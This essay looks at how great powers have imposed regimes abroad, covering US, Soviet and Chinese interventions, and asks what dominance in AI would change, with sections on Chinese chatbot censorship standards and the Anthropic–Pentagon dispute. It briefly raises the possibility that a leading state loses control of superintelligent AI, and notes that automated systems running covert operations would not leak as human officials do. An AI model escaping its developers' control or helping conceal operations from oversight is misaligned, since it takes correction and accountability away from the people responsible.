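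In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. China voted in favor, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The same month Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

China's position is consistent with its professed principle of non-interference, and it also suits China's interests. China is behind in computing power, so it gains from rules that restrain the leading country. It also censors its own chatbots, so it benefits from a norm that each state decides what its chatbots may say. The proposals don't test China's commitment to its ideals, because they include no promise that would go against its interests, such as one not to sell surveillance systems to other governments.

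### Core socialist values in open models

China regulates the content of AI directly. Since August 2023, anyone who offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to "uphold core socialist values." The twelve official values include democracy and freedom as well as patriotism and harmony. The same article of the regulation bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity.

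A 2024 technical standard turns this into tests. Developers must keep at least 2,000 questions for checking what their model generates, and at least 90 percent of its sampled answers must pass. They must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 percent of them. A third set contains questions the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent of these, so developers cannot pass by making it refuse all political questions.

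The regulation does not apply to services offered only abroad. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the numbers learned in training), so anyone can run or retrain a copy. A foreign company that downloads a model avoids the filters on the developer's website but still gets whatever training put into the weights.

Training did affect the answers of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2025 an office of the US Commerce Department reported that they echoed four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The office ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the difference. The department also promotes American AI exports, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation.

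A buyer can remove much of the slant from an open-weight model by retraining it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model that answered questions the original avoided. Its staff identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on some 40,000 prompts about them. China cannot recall or switch off a model once somebody has downloaded it, whereas OpenAI can change ChatGPT for every user overnight. Open weights therefore give the exporting state less lasting control, though most users will probably never retrain a model.

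### Whose slant is it?

In an independent study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set 100 times. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused less than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The gap persisted in English, which suggests that it came from developers' deliberate choices and not only from the censored Chinese internet text in the models' training data.

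American models also appear to have a slant. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the answers of 24 leading models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. The study measured perceptions, and an accurate answer can look slanted to someone who dislikes it.

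The two studies suggest that bias in Chinese and American models comes from different sources, though they covered different subjects and so cannot show which country's models are more biased. Chinese models avoid subjects that the Chinese state wants avoided. American models leaned away from the party in power in Washington, which then tried to correct them through government purchasing rules. A foreigner who uses an American chatbot therefore gets views closer to those of its developers and its training text than to those of the American government.

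### Anthropic and the Pentagon

However, a developer's values may not survive a dispute with its own government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and argued that a private company should not decide what an elected government may do. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit, even as American forces were using Claude in operations against Iran. OpenAI (2026) then announced an agreement with the Pentagon that ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Since the Pentagon accepted similar limits from OpenAI, the dispute was probably as much about who decides how the models are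 used as about the particular uses. Neither company's limit on surveillance covered people outside the United States.

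## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In its AI deals with the Gulf monarchies, Washington asked for alignment and investment and left their systems of government unchanged. Many, but not all, of the older cases follow the same pattern. The table applies the four tests to thirteen interventions by the three powers.

| Case | Why this target | Who took over | What officials said in private | What won |
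|---|---|---|---|---|
| US in Japan, 1945–52 | Defeated enemy | Elected governments | Democracy, later recovery and bases | Ideals at first, then interests |
| US in Iran, 1953 | Oil dispute, fear of communism | A general Washington and London had picked | Stability, revenue, Soviet influence | Interests |
| US in Guatemala, 1954 | Communists close to the president | A colonel the CIA had picked | Mostly communism | Interests |
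| US in Chile, 1970–73 | Precedent of an elected Marxist | Pinochet, not Washington's choice | Influence, with objections on principle | Interests |
| US in Angola, 1975 | Soviet-backed side winning | The side Washington opposed | Credibility after Vietnam | Congress stopped the operation |
| US in the Philippines, 1986 | Failing ally with American bases | Aquino, after an election and a revolt | Democracy, bases, guerrillas | Little conflict by then |
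| US in Chile, 1988 | Ally who had become a liability | Aylwin, elected in 1989 | Democracy, limiting communists | Little conflict |
| US in Venezuela, 2026 | Oil, migration, rivals' influence | Maduro's deputy | Records still secret | Interests |
| US in Iran, 2026 | Nuclear program, enmity with Israel | Khamenei's son, not Washington's choice | Records still secret | Interests |
| USSR in Hungary, 1956 | Ally slipping away | Kádár, Moscow's choice | Socialism, Western gains | Control over equality |
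| USSR in Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Weakening party control | Dubček briefly, then Husák | Socialism, broken promises | Control over equality |
| USSR in Afghanistan, 1979 | Doubts about Amin's loyalty | Karmal, Moscow's choice | The revolution, Soviet security | Control over equality |
| China in Burma, 1968–78 | Nearby rebels it could guide | Nobody, since the rebels never won | Few records | Revolution over non-interference |

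In nearly all of these cases, the intervening power cared about the target government's foreign alignment. How badly a government treated its own people does little to explain whether it became a target. The clearest difference among the American cases is whether Washington picked the successor in advance or voters chose one when American officials expected a friendly result.

China's war in Burma differs from the other cases because China put an ideal ahead of its diplomatic advantage for longer than either superpower did in any of them.

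### Sixty-four covert attempts

Thirteen cases, most of them famous, cannot show how common such conduct was. O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) has the fullest count for the United States, listing 64 covert and six overt attempts at regime change. She explained on the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she included an operation only if at least three government documents showed that regime change was its aim. She had expected to find perhaps 20 cases. She counted each campaign as one case, so Cuba from 1960 to 1968 counts once, although it included the Bay of Pigs landing, an assassination program and several coup attempts.

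This standard keeps out rumors, but it also leaves out operations whose files were destroyed or never released. O'Rourke doubts that she found every case, and nobody has been able to build an equally thorough list for the Soviet Union or China.

The United States backed authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert attempts. Many of the targets were communist dictatorships, where an exile army with no interest in elections may have been the only opposition available, and backing it did not destroy a democracy. At least six cases, by O'Rourke's count, are more telling because Washington tried to replace a liberal democracy with authoritarian rule. It encouraged a change to democracy in about one-eighth of the covert attempts and in three of the six overt ones.

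The side that Washington backed came to power in 25 of the covert attempts, or 39 percent. The rate was about 10 percent against Soviet allies, 43 percent against non-aligned states and 70 percent against America's own allies. Attempts to influence an election succeeded in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 4 of 35 attempts to arm rebels. Some of those election winners were already ahead in the polls, so they may have won without the CIA's help. Still, the governments most vulnerable to American interference were often friendly ones, where the United States had the best contacts and arguably the least need to interfere.

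Secrecy mostly failed as well. In 70 percent of the cases somebody publicly accused the United States at the time.

### Covert action and the democratic peace

The six operations against liberal democracies are relevant to the theory of the democratic peace, which holds that liberal democracies rarely or never go to war with one another. Critics say that American covert action against elected governments refutes the theory or is at least an exception to it.

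According to *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War*, defenders of the theory have replied that the targets were not stable, long-established democracies. That describes Guatemala in 1954 reasonably well, but not Chile in 1970. The defenders also say that covert action falls short of war as defined by the Correlates of War project, a standard database that sets the threshold at 1,000 battle deaths. The United States plainly did not fight such a war against Allende.

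The second reply preserves the theory's literal claim but weakens the explanation many of its supporters give, that democracies keep the peace because they regard each other's governments as legitimate. Nixon publicly accepted the legitimacy of Allende's government while working to undermine it. Legitimacy may still have helped rule out an invasion, but it did not protect Chile from subversion. Consistent with this, Nedal and Schramm found that whether a target was a democracy made no significant difference to the odds of covert action.

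### What happened to democracy afterward

Officials often said that a temporary strongman would prepare the way for democracy. Several researchers have checked whether this happened on average.

*Do superpower interventions have short and long term consequences for democracy?* (Berger, Corvalan and colleagues, 2013) covers interventions by both superpowers during the Cold War, including those of their secret services. When the United States propped up a leader, democracy in that country declined significantly in the short and medium term. The decline faded once the intervention ended, but interventions often lasted a long time. Soviet interventions had an effect of similar size, though the estimate was less reliable. An earlier version of the research, *Superpower Interventions and their Consequences for Democracy* (Easterly, Satyanath and Berger, 2008), put the loss at about 33 percent for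 each superpower. The later article is more cautious about the Soviet effect and is the better guide.

These results are hard to interpret because great powers tend to intervene in troubled countries, where democracy might have declined anyway. In *Forced to Be Free?*, Monten and Downes (2013) tried to account for this by matching countries where a foreign power had removed the leader with similar countries where none had. They examined 70 such removals by many powers in the twentieth century and found that, on average, the countries gained little democracy.

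Powers that replaced a foreign leader but left the rest of the political system alone were the least likely to bring democracy. Powers that also built new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, did better, but only in countries that were already fairly rich, had no deep ethnic divisions and had some experience of representative government. Japan met these conditions in 1945, but Iraq largely did not in 2003. In a third group of cases, including France and Belgium in 1945, countries regained democracies that German occupation had interrupted, so these cases are weak evidence on whether outsiders can create a new one.

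*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten's summary of their research for policymakers, finds that democratic powers were no more successful than authoritarian ones at bringing democracy to countries where they imposed regime change. This counts against the assumption that a power's influence spreads its own values. The United States was no more successful than other democracies.

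The political scientist Mark Peceny accepts much of this but thinks the list of cases may be too narrow. In *Article Review 26* (Peceny, 2014), he points out that a case counts only if a foreign power forced the leader out. This excludes the Philippines during the communist rebellion after the Second World War and El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed its own allies to hold more honest elections, with some success. It also excludes failures such as Angola. Peceny adds that efforts to build democratic institutions were associated with more democracy in the simpler comparisons. The relationship weakened only in the matched comparisons, where it was significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent.

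The matched comparisons deserve more weight, as Peceny agrees. But his point about allies matters because a power can often influence a friendly government without removing anyone. Chile in 1988 is an example that a list of forced removals would leave out.

### American exports after CIA interventions

The evidence on commerce comes mainly from Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Imperialism?*. They counted a country as under American influence in any year when the CIA had installed its leader or was secretly helping the leader stay in power. Of 166 countries, 51 met this definition at some point between 1947 and 1989, and the KGB intervened successfully in 25.

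They then compared each country with itself, in years with and without a CIA-backed leader, allowing for income, distance, trade agreements and anything that affected all countries in the same year. Imports from the United States, relative to the size of the economy, were about 34 percent higher in the years of influence (the estimate is a difference of 0.293 in logarithms). Total imports did not change, so American goods were replacing goods from elsewhere. Exports to the United States did not rise significantly.

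The details suggest that the increase in purchases of American goods came from political favors. The increase was largest for goods that American companies were relatively bad at producing. It was also larger where the government made up more of the economy, and close to zero where the government's share was smallest, so officials were probably doing the buying. American aid and loans explain at most 16 percent of the increase. If the new leaders had simply been more pro-Western, they should have bought more from other Western countries too, but they did not.

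One reason for caution is that the economists count Chile as under American influence from 1973 to 1988 because the CIA supposedly installed Pinochet in a coup. Senate investigators found no evidence of direct American involvement in that coup, and by 1988 Washington was helping his opponents. Another is that the effect shrank to 0.085 and was no longer significant when the economists looked only at year-to-year changes. They argue that this method understates the effect because the CIA was active for only part of the first and last years.

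The result also seems to conflict with O'Rourke's finding that installed governments were no more likely to increase their trade with the United States, though the two may be compatible. Berger and colleagues included leaders whom the CIA had only helped to stay in power, and they measured imports and exports separately, a distinction that a measure of total trade would obscure. But they found similar effects for installed and supported leaders, so including supported leaders does not fully explain the disagreement.

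Even if the increase is real, it shows who profited but not why the CIA acted. The economists say they cannot identify exactly why exports rose, though they think the most likely cause is lobbying by American companies.

### Helping one side in a free election

Besides respecting or canceling an election, a great power can try to decide who wins it. Levin (2016), in *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers*, collected every known attempt by the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, to do this between 1946 and 2000. An act counted only if it was a deliberate attempt to help or hurt one side and carried a significant cost or risk. Secret campaign money and public threats to cut off aid counted, but neutral help with running a fair election did not.

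Levin found 117 interventions, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia. One of the two powers interfered in about one in nine of the period's 937 competitive national elections. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin 2025) extends the list to 2014 and has 37.4 percent more cases, or about 160.

The American lead does not necessarily mean that the United States was less scrupulous than the Soviet Union, which did not need to influence elections in countries where it had abolished free ones. Levin's Soviet evidence is better than one might expect, because a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled out summaries of the agency's secret files. Levin left out China because no comparable source exists for it.

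The interventions did not always favor democrats. Before Thailand's 1969 election, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to the military rulers' party. By contrast, in Japan and in Chile in 1964, it funded one side but otherwise respected the elections.

### Security, ideology, commerce and misjudgment

O'Rourke attributes American regime-change operations to security concerns. In her account, Washington acted only when it had a lasting policy conflict with the target government and a plausible local alternative whose foreign policy it would prefer. She divides the operations into roughly equal thirds: those meant to weaken a current military rival, those meant to stop a government from becoming a threat, and those meant to keep the United States dominant in its own region.

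Ryan Grauer's objection, that a new leader would face the same pressures as the old one, also applies to types of government. Rovner and colleagues point out that realism, O'Rourke's school of thought, explains states' behavior mainly by the distribution of power among them, and so gives no reason why the type of government should matter. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer, observed that some regimes evidently look more attractive as allies than others, which the theory does not explain.

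O'Rourke answered that her realism is "neoclassical," meaning that international competition gives a state the incentive to act, while conditions inside both countries affect when and how it does so. This is a fair defense of the label, but it only partly answers Lindsay. By her own account, American officials wrongly assumed that communist governments all followed a single foreign policy. If so, they were using ideology to predict which governments would be friendly, so ideology belongs in the explanation.

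The political scientist John Owen gives ideology a larger role. In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002), Owen collected about 200 cases since the sixteenth century in which states used force to promote their preferred institutions abroad. The cases cluster in periods when rival ideologies divided whole regions, first Catholics and Protestants, then monarchists and republicans, and in the twentieth century communists, fascists and liberals. At such times rulers' beliefs are a good guide to which side they will take in a war, so a state can also gain allies by exporting its institutions. This explanation fits Eastern Europe after 1945 very well but fits Iran in 1953 badly, because the United States strengthened a monarch there and did nothing to spread its own system.

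Some surprising evidence supports the commercial explanation. Arindrajit Dube, Ethan Kaplan and Suresh Naidu (2011) examined the share prices of American companies that stood to gain from coups in Iran, Guatemala, Cuba and Chile. According to Berger and colleagues, shares in companies with connections to the CIA rose immediately after officials secretly authorized the operations, and this rise was larger than the one after the coups themselves. Somebody had apparently leaked the plans to investors. But investors can profit from a policy whatever its motive, and a commercial motive cannot easily explain why Eisenhower's government sued United Fruit five days after Arbenz resigned.

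Misjudgment helps explain why governments kept doing something that usually failed, more than it serves as a competing motive. Washington's first 18 attempts to weaken current military rivals by covert regime change all failed. O'Rourke told Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that studies for Kennedy, Nixon and Obama all found that such operations rarely worked, and each president went ahead with another. She explains that the operations demanded little of Washington, since most of the people who died were not Americans. They also let a president act without going to war, and small programs tended to grow once they had started.

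Security is the best single explanation of why the United States picked the governments it did. Commerce influenced some of the terms that followed, and ideology affected which governments looked dangerous. But none of the three alone explains why the same country wrote a democratic constitution for Japan and, eight years later, overthrew an elected president in Guatemala.

### When a power trusts foreign voters

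The rule that best fits these cases is that a power backs democracy where it expects voters to choose friendly governments. In 2006, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs made the stronger claim that democracies prefer friendly dictators because free elections abroad are risky. Peceny notes that Downes and Monten's data count against this claim, since several democracies did try to build democratic institutions in the countries where they intervened. The first rule allows for both support for dictators and attempts to build democracy.

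Under this rule, the power backs elections when *p* + *d* is greater than *q*. Here *p* is the chance, in the power's own estimate, that free voters would choose a friendly government, and *q* is the chance that the best available strongman would stay in office and stay friendly. The extra risk the power will accept for the sake of democracy is *d*, which is zero for a power that cares nothing for democracy.

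Suppose a large republic has naval bases in two invented countries, Tarn and Velda, both ruled by friendly dictators. Tarn's dictator is ill and his officers are quarreling, so *q* is only 0.5. Most people in Tarn like the republic, and *p* is 0.8. In Velda the dictator is secure, with a *q* of 0.9, but the public hates the base and *p* is 0.4. A republic with a *d* of zero will send weapons to Velda's dictator and promote elections in Tarn, where its ambassador may speak sincerely in favor of freedom.

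A republic that values democracy somewhat, with a *d* of 0.2, will make the same decisions, because 1.0 is greater than 0.5 in Tarn and 0.6 is less than 0.9 in Velda. These decisions alone would not let an observer tell the two republics apart. Their ideals show most clearly when the dictator is a slightly safer choice than the voters. If Tarn's dictator recovers and *q* rises to 0.9, for example, the first republic will drop the elections and the second will keep pressing for them.

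The republic can also change the odds by secretly paying for a friendly party's campaign in Velda, which may raise *p* far enough to make an election acceptable. The 81 American interventions on Levin's first list can therefore be compatible with a general preference for democracy.

Chile fits the rule well. Washington refused to back a coup in 1964, when it expected Frei to win, sought one in 1970, when Allende won, and supported a free vote in 1988, when the likely winners were moderates. In the Philippines, Marcos's prospects worsened sharply between Reagan's directive of February 1985 and the army revolt a year later, and American policy changed with them.

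The end of the Cold War also made foreign voters look safer in general, because few were still likely to elect an ally of Moscow. According to the Cato Institute (2020), nearly every administration since has professed a policy of spreading democracy. It quotes the Clinton administration's claim that a larger community of democracies serves all of America's strategic interests. Anyone who believes this claim has a high *p* for almost every country.

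The word "expects" matters because officials can be wrong. President George W. Bush's administration pressed for the Palestinian election of January 2006 to go ahead. Hamas, which the United States considers a terrorist organization, won, and the administration then cut off aid to the new government.

The rule could become circular if historians inferred officials' expectations only from their actions. It can be tested only where records show what officials expected before they acted, as the records do for Chile in 1964 and Japan in 1958.

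### Cases that fit badly

Japan in 1946 fits the rule only in part. MacArthur had reason to think a democratic Japan would be peaceful, and he ran little risk with an army occupying the country. But the rule does not explain constitutional clauses that had nothing to do with Japan's alignment with the United States, such as equal rights for wives. The low risk may have allowed the Americans in Tokyo to act on conviction.

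The Soviet Union followed a similar rule. It tolerated competitive elections in Finland, where governments kept good relations with Moscow, and imposed one-party rule in Hungary, where voters had rejected the communists. Czechoslovakia is the exception, since Moscow invaded despite Dubček's promises of loyalty.

Mao's support for the Burmese rebels fits the rule less well. A version that mentions only friendly governments cannot explain why he was willing to lose a tolerable neighbor to promote a revolution.

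Venezuela is the most awkward recent case. Machado's camp was friendly to Washington and had apparently won the last election, so *p* was high, yet Trump kept Maduro's deputy in power. In *When Regimes Must Change* (2026), John Bolton, a former national security adviser to Trump, criticized the administration's approach in Venezuela, where the opposition looked capable of governing. Bolton has long supported regime change, so he was not objecting to intervention itself.

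To cover this case, the rule needs a further condition, which is that the power must be able to put the voters' choice in office by means it is willing to use. In Venezuela that might have required an occupation. Three days after the raid, Alexander Downes suggested that it might turn out to have removed the leader without fully changing the regime, according to Defense Priorities' *Trump's new imperialism recalls a dark period of U.S.-led regime change* (2026). In Downes and Monten's data, interventions of that kind are the least likely to bring democracy. Before the raid, Downes and O'Rourke had warned in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that an attempt to overthrow Maduro would not end well. Because most of Maduro's government is still in place, their warning about what follows an overthrow has not been fully tested.

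The same condition helps to explain Iran. About an hour after the first strikes in February 2026, Trump told Iranians, "Now is the time to seize control of your destiny" (Fortune, 2026). In a free election, Iranians might well have chosen a friendlier government. But the United States could not give them one without conquering the country. Within weeks it was negotiating with the government it had told them to overthrow.

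## What the record predicts about a state dominant in AI

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI expect freedom to spread with American power. The historical cases support a less hopeful forecast:

1. A state's security establishment would decide how the state used its most powerful AI abroad.
2. When foreign-policy alignment and professed ideals have conflicted, security establishments have usually chosen alignment.
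3. A state dominant in AI would choose in much the same way.
4. It would therefore spread alignment first, and would spread its political system only where it expected this to produce friendly governments.

Security officials would probably direct how the AI is used, although private companies build it in the United States. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for some purposes, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. But investment seems to have mattered as much as security in the Gulf deals. If commercial officials were in charge, they might use the AI more to promote American business than to align other states with the United States, which would be no better for professed ideals.

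The preference for alignment has the most evidence, despite exceptions such as Mao's war in Burma and the Japanese constitution. The weakest step is the assumption that a dominant state would behave like earlier powers, because nearly all the cases come from states that feared a rival or had limited reach. Leaders with neither problem might act on their ideals or stop professing them.

### The case for democracies in the lead

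*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes one of the best-known arguments for American leadership in AI. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give whoever had it first a decisive military advantage. He compares the advantage from a lead of a year or two with that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. A dictator with superintelligence could also replace his police and soldiers with obedient machines and never fear a coup.

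The Gulf War is a good example of military dominance but an awkward precedent for spreading freedom. The coalition restored Kuwait's hereditary ruler. President George H. W. Bush had urged Iraqis to force Saddam Hussein from power, but when many rebelled, American forces stood by while Saddam crushed them.

Aschenbrenner's plan also puts alignment first. Once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China and other adversaries a share of AI's benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in their affairs if they accepted limits on dangerous AI. This deal may be wise, since a cornered nuclear power is dangerous, but it would leave more than a billion people under one-party rule.

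In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991," with democracies permanently in the stronger position. He did not think this would happen by itself, and saw no strong reason to believe that AI favors democracy. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) added that coalition members would have to reject AI-powered repression but would keep full authority over their own affairs.

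There are precedents for and against such a coalition keeping to its conditions. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 professes democracy and individual liberty in its preamble, yet Portugal, a dictatorship, was a founding member because the allies wanted bases in the Azores. The European Community kept Spain out under Francisco Franco and admitted it in 1986, after it had become a democracy. Its members made laws together, so they had to care how each was governed. A coalition built around AI would want electricity, money and sites for data centers. The Gulf monarchies have plenty of all three, and Washington has already accepted them as partners without political conditions.

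Supporters of democratic leadership also have a good historical argument about what happens without it. According to Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?*, the number of democracies had doubled by 1920, but many fell over the next two decades, when Britain and France were weak from war and the United States had withdrawn from Europe. The Depression also did much of the damage, so the period doesn't isolate the effect of democratic power. But it still gives reason to doubt that democracy would do equally well whichever country was strongest.

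Other critics doubt that a closed coalition could achieve its aims. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, points out that an engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and that a coalition cannot inspect laboratories in countries it excludes. He adds that poor countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. A country that had no part in writing the rules might reasonably see them as conditions for siding with the coalition.

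Tegmark's *The AGI Entente Delusion* calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. One reason to agree is that nobody yet knows how to reliably control superintelligence. If the leading state lost control of its AI, neither its ideals nor its interests would predict much about what followed.

### Judging states by their conduct abroad

Robert Wright, writing in Nonzero, thinks Americans ask the wrong question when they compare the domestic political systems of the United States and China. He asks whether an extraterrestrial who was loyal to neither country and had watched Earth for half a century would obviously conclude that China would do more damage with a technology that gave it power over the whole planet. Wright accepts, for the sake of argument, that China's authoritarianism is a distinctive danger. He argues only that American dominance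 would be dangerous too, and he favors talks with China over a race. Current Affairs is harsher, calling Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic."

A state's conduct abroad is a better guide than its constitution to how it will treat foreigners. But the extraterrestrial would be comparing a country that had global reach throughout those fifty years with one that did not. It would also need to look at more than invasions, since counting only those leaves out China's aid to the Khmer Rouge.

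Arjun Panickssery draws nearly the opposite lesson from American history. He writes that the Americans and the Soviets interfered abroad for "basically ideological rather than self-interested motives," whereas China has little history of such interference. He separates three fears that people conflate when they discuss losing the AI race: that China might overthrow Western governments, that other countries might copy a richer China, and that China might become too strong for the United States to overthrow. He considers the first fear unfounded.

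If Panickssery is right, a dominant United States would be more likely to impose democracy than the four steps imply, and Beijing would have good reason to worry. It already has some reason, because Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, wants democracies' intelligence services to have AI that could help them "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." He also raises the possibility that the world cannot accept autocracy at all once AI is powerful enough.

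During the Cold War, the United States usually backed authoritarian forces in its covert attempts at regime change, which looks much more like a campaign against communism than one for democracy. Such a campaign would probably weaken once no hostile ideology remained.

China may have held back only because it was weak, as Panickssery concedes, so its restraint is poor evidence about what it would do without limits. One of Panickssery's readers replied that China would obviously take over the world if it had a monopoly on superintelligence and could do so easily. "Obviously" is too strong, since a state can dominate others without wanting to govern them.

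### Citizens, foreigners and moral progress

In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, someone who was neither American nor Chinese asked why so many people thought American AGI would be better than Chinese AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. The questioner wanted to know what life would be like for a non-citizen under each government.

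Most of the replies defending the United States concerned its domestic institutions: courts, a free press and elections that let voters change direction every few years. Outsiders would also be more likely to hear about its accidents and reckless decisions. One skeptic answered that the leading laboratories publish little in either country. Another thought China would share the wealth from AI more fairly, and someone pointed out in response that Xi Jinping has spoken against generous welfare.

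These institutions are advantages, but they protect Americans much better than foreigners. Guatemalans and Chileans had no vote in American elections. American institutions did help foreigners when somebody inside them took up the cause, as Congress did over Angola. A non-citizen therefore has a better chance of finding an ally in Washington than in Beijing, but nobody knows how much such an ally would help against a state with no rivals.

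Some skeptics go further and argue that a Chinese lead might not be much worse. The Communist Party fears anything that could challenge its power, so it might be quicker than Washington to restrain an AI slipping out of control. Fear of a challenge can also make officials hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did after the Chernobyl accident.

A more ambitious argument for a liberal country concerns moral progress beyond this century. Ideas about who deserves moral concern have changed greatly, and people who campaigned against slavery or for women's rights needed the freedom to argue for unpopular views. A society that lets people argue and experiment is more likely to discover its current mistakes. On this view, Chinese dominance would do lasting harm even if most people lived comfortably, because they would not be free to make further moral discoveries. Aschenbrenner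 defends democracy on similar grounds, saying that he does not know what the right values are.

The argument is persuasive about what a liberal society can do for itself, but it does not show that such a society would give others the same freedom. The United States of 1953 was capable of great moral change at home, as the civil rights movement soon proved, but it still strengthened a monarch in Iran. The argument would also be much weaker if one group of American leaders used AI to stay in power.

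An optimist could also argue on China's behalf that a government nobody could overthrow might have less reason to punish dissent. Hungary's more relaxed culture in the years after 1956 offers a little support for this, though people who can say what they like but have no power to change anything are not very free.

### What dominance would change

A state may never achieve this sort of lead. Drexel thinks it's unlikely, because Chinese models tend to trail American ones by only months, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. If a state did pull far ahead, its situation would differ from that of the Cold War powers in at least six ways.

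A state dominant in AI would have no rival to fear. This should make its ideals easier to follow, because it would have less reason to support a friendly dictator whose country could not join the other side. But a rival also makes leaders cautious. Sebastian Mallaby observes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that the only atomic bombs ever used in war fell during the American monopoly. That monopoly also provides evidence of restraint, since from 1945 to 1949 the United States did not use its atomic bombs to stop Moscow from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe. The absence of a rival therefore has mixed effects, giving a state more freedom to act on its ideals but less reason to hold back.

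AI would let a dominant state intervene with fewer resources. Presidents were already tempted into covert operations because these required few resources, even though they usually failed. They would probably order more if AI reduced the resources needed and improved the odds of success. Easier intervention could also help democracy by making it possible to install an elected government without an occupation where one is now needed, as it might have in Venezuela. But better technology does not guarantee success. The United States was far better armed than the Taliban, who still returned to power in 2021.

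A state dominant in AI would depend less on local allies. Washington tolerated Ferdinand Marcos largely for his bases, and a state whose drones needed no foreign airfields could be stricter with a ruler like him. But local allies also limit what their sponsors can do, because they have their own supporters and sometimes break their promises. A dominant state that could use AI to run another country's police and tax offices would get more of what it wanted, whether its aims were good or bad.

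The dominant state would also need the cooperation of fewer of its own people, which would mostly make it easier to act against its ideals. Amodei points out that trained soldiers are more likely than a fully automated drone army to refuse unlawful orders. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly notes that dictators have always depended on human enforcers. In Chile in 1988, Pinochet's plan to stay in power failed partly because the police and the other members of the junta would not cooperate.

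Amodei wants courts, legislatures and senior human officers to oversee autonomous weapons, and he would ban their use at home. He accepts that armies may need them against foreign enemies. These rules could do a lot to protect Americans, but protection for people in other countries would depend on whether an American court or committee cared about their case.

Covert operations that needed fewer people would also leak less, making it easier for a state to act against its professed ideals in secret. Officials who resigned or talked to reporters helped stop the operation in Angola, and an AI system that planned supply flights would do neither unless its developers had designed it to. Developers could make secrecy harder by keeping complete records for congressional investigators, who have often had to work without them. The CIA destroyed most of its operational files on the Iranian coup, and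 an automated log might have survived if someone outside the agency had held a copy.

Interventions by a state dominant in AI would have longer-lasting results. The Shah fell in 1979, Pinochet lost a plebiscite, and the governments Moscow had installed in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989. Each change partly corrected an earlier intervention. Such corrections might not happen if AI let a client government watch everyone and replace its soldiers with machines. That would be good if the intervention had produced a democracy, but the effects of a mistake could last beyond the lifetimes of the people who made it.

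Finally, private developers would have trained their own values into the AI. In China this would change little, because the state requires developers to uphold its official values. In the United States companies make most of these choices, so ideals have some chance of spreading without a government decision. For example, a model may answer honest questions about an allied monarchy that the State Department might prefer not to answer. This influence would last only as long as developers could refuse the government, and a state that depended on AI for its dominance would have a strong reason to end their ability to refuse.

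### The years after 1991

The best available test of how a state behaves without a rival began when the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991. If the United States had supported dictators mainly out of fear of Moscow, its support for democracy should have increased afterward.

Scholars broadly agree that the United States took a more active role in promoting democracy after the Cold War. Bunce (2005) describes this change in *Democracy and Diversity in the Developing World*, and Badella argues in *Coming in from the Cold* that the security demands of a world with two superpowers had previously limited that role. In November 1991 Western donors suspended new aid to Kenya, whose president, Daniel arap Moi, had been a reliable ally. Moi legalized opposition parties within weeks.

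Haiti is harder to explain by interests alone. In 1994 President Bill Clinton sent some 20,000 troops to restore Jean-Bertrand Aristide, a left-wing priest and critic of American policy whom the army had overthrown three years earlier. Clinton also wanted to stop Haitian refugees from sailing to Florida and faced pressure from Black members of Congress. But he returned to power an elected leader whose overthrow an earlier administration might well have welcomed.

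The pattern extended beyond a few cases. Nikolay Marinov and Hein Goemans found in *Coups and Democracy* (2013) that the vast majority of successful coups before 1991 put durable rulers in power, while most later ones led to competitive elections. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), a summary of their research, reports that two-thirds of countries held such elections within five years of a coup. The countries most dependent on Western aid held elections first, which suggests that outside pressure played a part. That aid came from Europe as well as the United States, so the United States does not deserve all the credit.

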